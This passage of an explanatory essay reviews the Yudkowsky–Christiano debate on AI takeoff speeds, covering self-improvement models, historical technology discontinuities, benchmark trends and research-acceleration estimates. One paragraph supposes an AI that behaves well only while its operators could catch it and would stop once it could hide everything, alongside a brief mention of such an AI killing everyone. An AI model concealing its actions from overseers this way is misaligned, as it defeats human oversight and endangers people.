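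Yudkowsky objected that people can always find a measure afterwards on which a surprise looks predictable. He also said he did not recall AI researchers announcing a year ahead that they would soon beat the Go champions. Christiano isn't certain of his own view, and gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the debate.

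### Yudkowsky: smooth inputs, abrupt effects

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions will come first, but argues that a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. For example, an hour before the first nuclear reactor started a self-sustaining reaction, its builders had a pile of uranium and graphite that could almost sustain one, but it was of little use as a power source.

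Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of the biology behind human intelligence, but they have made no progress toward space travel. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small number of genetic changes gave humans many new abilities at once, so AI researchers may come across a design that does the same for AI.

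He also argues that behaviour can change abruptly even when ability doesn't. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it misbehaving, but an AI that could hide everything would not have that reason. A test of concealment might show a small gain between the two, and a composite score might show nothing unusual.

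He also does not expect a warning from economic statistics. He thinks regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker AI from having much effect on output, so growth would stay near its usual rate until an AI could bypass those obstacles, and he expects such an AI to kill everyone.

### AI that improves AI

The two men disagree most sharply about AI that does AI research. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron leads to k new ones on average. A reactor that starts with 1,000 neutrons has about 7 after 5,000 generations if k is 0.999, and about 148,000 if k is 1.001.

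A simple model applies this to AI. Suppose each unit of improvement lets AI produce k further units. One unit from human researchers then leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

provided that k is below 1.

| k | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total improvement | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | No limit |

The total doubles by the time k reaches 0.5, grows tenfold by 0.9, and has no limit once k reaches 1. If k takes years to rise from 0.5 to 1, researchers will see progress speed up well before that point. They will get almost no warning if one new idea raises k that far within days. Yudkowsky thinks AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in only a month, or even an hour.

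Christiano expects that the first AI able to improve itself explosively without human help would take years to do so. He guesses that the time needed halves about once a year. Going from two years to two hours takes 13 halvings, so an AI that needs two years would appear long before one that needs two hours, and would finish first. Cotra, who took part in the 2021 exchange, traced the disagreement to how quickly that first AI would improve itself. Yudkowsky expects it to be fast from the start.

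### How often other technologies have jumped

History gives a rough idea of how often to expect a jump. AI Impacts collected candidates from its own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others, then looked for measures with enough historical data. It found discontinuities, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, in about half of its 38 trends:

| Kind of discontinuity | Trends with at least one | Share |
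|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years of progress | 20 | 53% |
| At least 100 years | 15 | 39% |
| At least 100 years, and clearly outside the earlier trend | 12 | 32% |

Ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and nuclear weapons, produced all the discontinuities in the bottom row. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) looks for what such events have in common. One pattern is that steady progress stays hidden until it passes a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner but couldn't cross an ocean. Aeroplanes then gained speed and range for 16 years, and the first to cross the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Long-range missiles later broke the speed record for similar reasons, and Grace thinks someone following rocket speeds could have predicted it.

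Reasoning models may have followed a similar course. A training method that starts at a low level and improves quickly doesn't raise the record score until it overtakes the older method, and outsiders can't see it catching up if the developer keeps the early results private.

Fifteen of the trends also had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump makes faster progress afterwards more likely, which is what Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

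Discontinuities were also more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, which had 4.6 per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Developers care about overall performance more than any single feature, so a composite score should be less prone to jumps than a ship's tonnage. The ratings of chess programs, one of only two AI trends in the survey, were so smooth that a result four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. An invention can also be far ahead of trend on one measure without a clear advantage on another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

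The 32% is a loose upper bound, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because AI Impacts chose trends in which it suspected a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a separate sample of 50 technologies and finds 12 big discontinuities. If a third of those met AI Impacts' strictest standard, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%, but the one-third figure is an assumption.

On average, large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of the total progress in the trends AI Impacts studied. Most progress was therefore gradual, even in a sample chosen for jumps, which favours Christiano's view as a starting assumption. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he bases his forecast on what he thinks is special about intelligence, not on how often technologies jump.

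### What the record of scores can test

Neither man made predictions about the ECI, which didn't exist in 2021, but their arguments imply some:

| | If progress is gradual | If progress can be sudden | ECI and related evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate models | A slightly weaker model precedes each leader | A leader may have no close predecessor | Ten record steps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, none above 7 points |
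| Size of jumps | Months, or a few years in neglected areas | No upper limit | About 19 months for o1-mini and o1 together |
| Agreement between measures | Scores and practical value rise together | Scores may rise long before practical value does | Practical value seems to lag behind scores |
| Lags between developers | Rivals catch up within months | One developer may pull far ahead | Since GPT-4 lost the lead, a median of about seven weeks in first place |

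Three of the four rows fit the gradual view better, at least for released models. Rivals quickly copied even the new training method. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-mini's score about four months after o1-mini came out.

The row on agreement gives Yudkowsky some support. Christiano said in 2021 that if AI looked very capable but added little value, that would be a sign that Yudkowsky was right. Naam's finding that benchmark hours are growing faster than useful hours and Hong's report that no leading model met the standard of an employee both point in that direction. But models do add value, and slow adoption would also explain a lag of a year or two.

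Their predictions about the cause of progress were more specific. Christiano thought that larger networks, perhaps with a different training objective, would be enough to fix GPT-3's tendency not to really follow what was going on. Yudkowsky expected the fix to require a major new architecture. Reasoning models are closer to Christiano's prediction, because reinforcement learning changes the training objective and DeepSeek-R1 kept its predecessor's architecture.

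However, Christiano agreed that a big break in the relationship between model size and performance would count in Yudkowsky's favour. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 somewhat resembles such a break, since the score rose 22 points while pretraining loss hardly changed. Whether it counts depends on whether reinforcement learning is a new source of ability or another way to use compute.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also predicted how quickly AI would pass through the human range, from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best. Chess and Go programs took decades to go from strong amateur to champion. Yudkowsky predicted that this passage would keep getting shorter, and Christiano that it would take years rather than decades. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years.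 On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. Reasoning models overtook the experts about a year later.

Both men can claim this result. Yudkowsky foresaw the problem, worrying that someone would collect the data, find that the periods were shortening, and hear from Christiano that he expected the trend to continue. (Margondai and colleagues also warn that companies themselves reported most of the strongest results.)

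Neither side's central claim can be tested against the record so far. World output has not doubled in four years, so the sequence Christiano predicts hasn't begun, and Yudkowsky expects the decisive break only after AI crosses a threshold it hasn't reached. Until then, both would mostly predict that existing trends continue. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity, including benchmark results, but Yudkowsky said he knew little about the period before the end. Christiano's complaint about this is fair, because if a theory makes the same short-term predictions as its rival, its supporters can't cite short-term surprises as evidence for it. For the same reason, Christiano's supporters can't treat a smooth ECI as proof that no threshold lies ahead.

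### Where the argument stands in 2025 and 2026

The argument has since moved from sudden jumps to the rate of progress, because AI now does enough research for people to ask how much it is speeding up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes an earlier model in which Davidson anticipated this effect. In the model, early systems speed up research slightly, later ones speed it up more, and near-human systems that do most of the work speed it up many times over.

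Invented numbers show what this would look like. Suppose human researchers produce 10 units of progress a year, and AI's contribution starts at 1 unit and doubles annually:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 26 | 42 |

The pace rises without a jump, and it has nearly doubled before AI contributes as much as people do. Cotra and Mowshowitz both think AI is already accelerating research substantially, and Mowshowitz thinks AI could be repeatedly designing better AI by 2027. The best argument for their view is that METR attributes most of Anthropic's roughly doubled pace to AI, so the effect may already be measurable. This would also fit Christiano's view that acceleration is continuous, so someone can expect much faster progress without expecting a sudden takeoff.

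Some forecasts of early AGI don't require faster progress. Khoja gives even odds that the AGI Score will reach 95% by the end of 2028. That would require a rise of 38 points in about three years and five months after GPT-5, or roughly 11 points a year, slightly less than the average between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Those who expect progress to level off include *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which forecasts a slowdown unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. The strongest general argument on this side is that the slowest step limits the whole process. If AI makes a share f of research work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole speeds up by

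1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI does 80% of research work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only 5 times as fast. The remaining 20% might be waiting for computers to finish experiments, or deciding which experiments to run.

The formula overstates how firm the limit is, because researchers can reorganise their work around whatever is scarce. With abundant AI labour, for example, they could analyse each experiment more thoroughly and run fewer of them. Christiano also pointed out that any accurate measure of AI's effect on research already includes the bottlenecks, since it measures the whole field's output.

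The size of the slow part depends heavily on whether AI learns to manage long projects. Margondai and colleagues cite results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in which the best systems scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32 hours. Those figures are at least a year old, and models can now handle much longer tasks. METR's more recent finding that models are weaker where success depends on judgement is better evidence that a bottleneck remains. If AI's judgement improves as quickly as its coding did, the slow part could shrink from 20% of the work to 5%, which would raise the limit from 5 times the old pace to 20 times.
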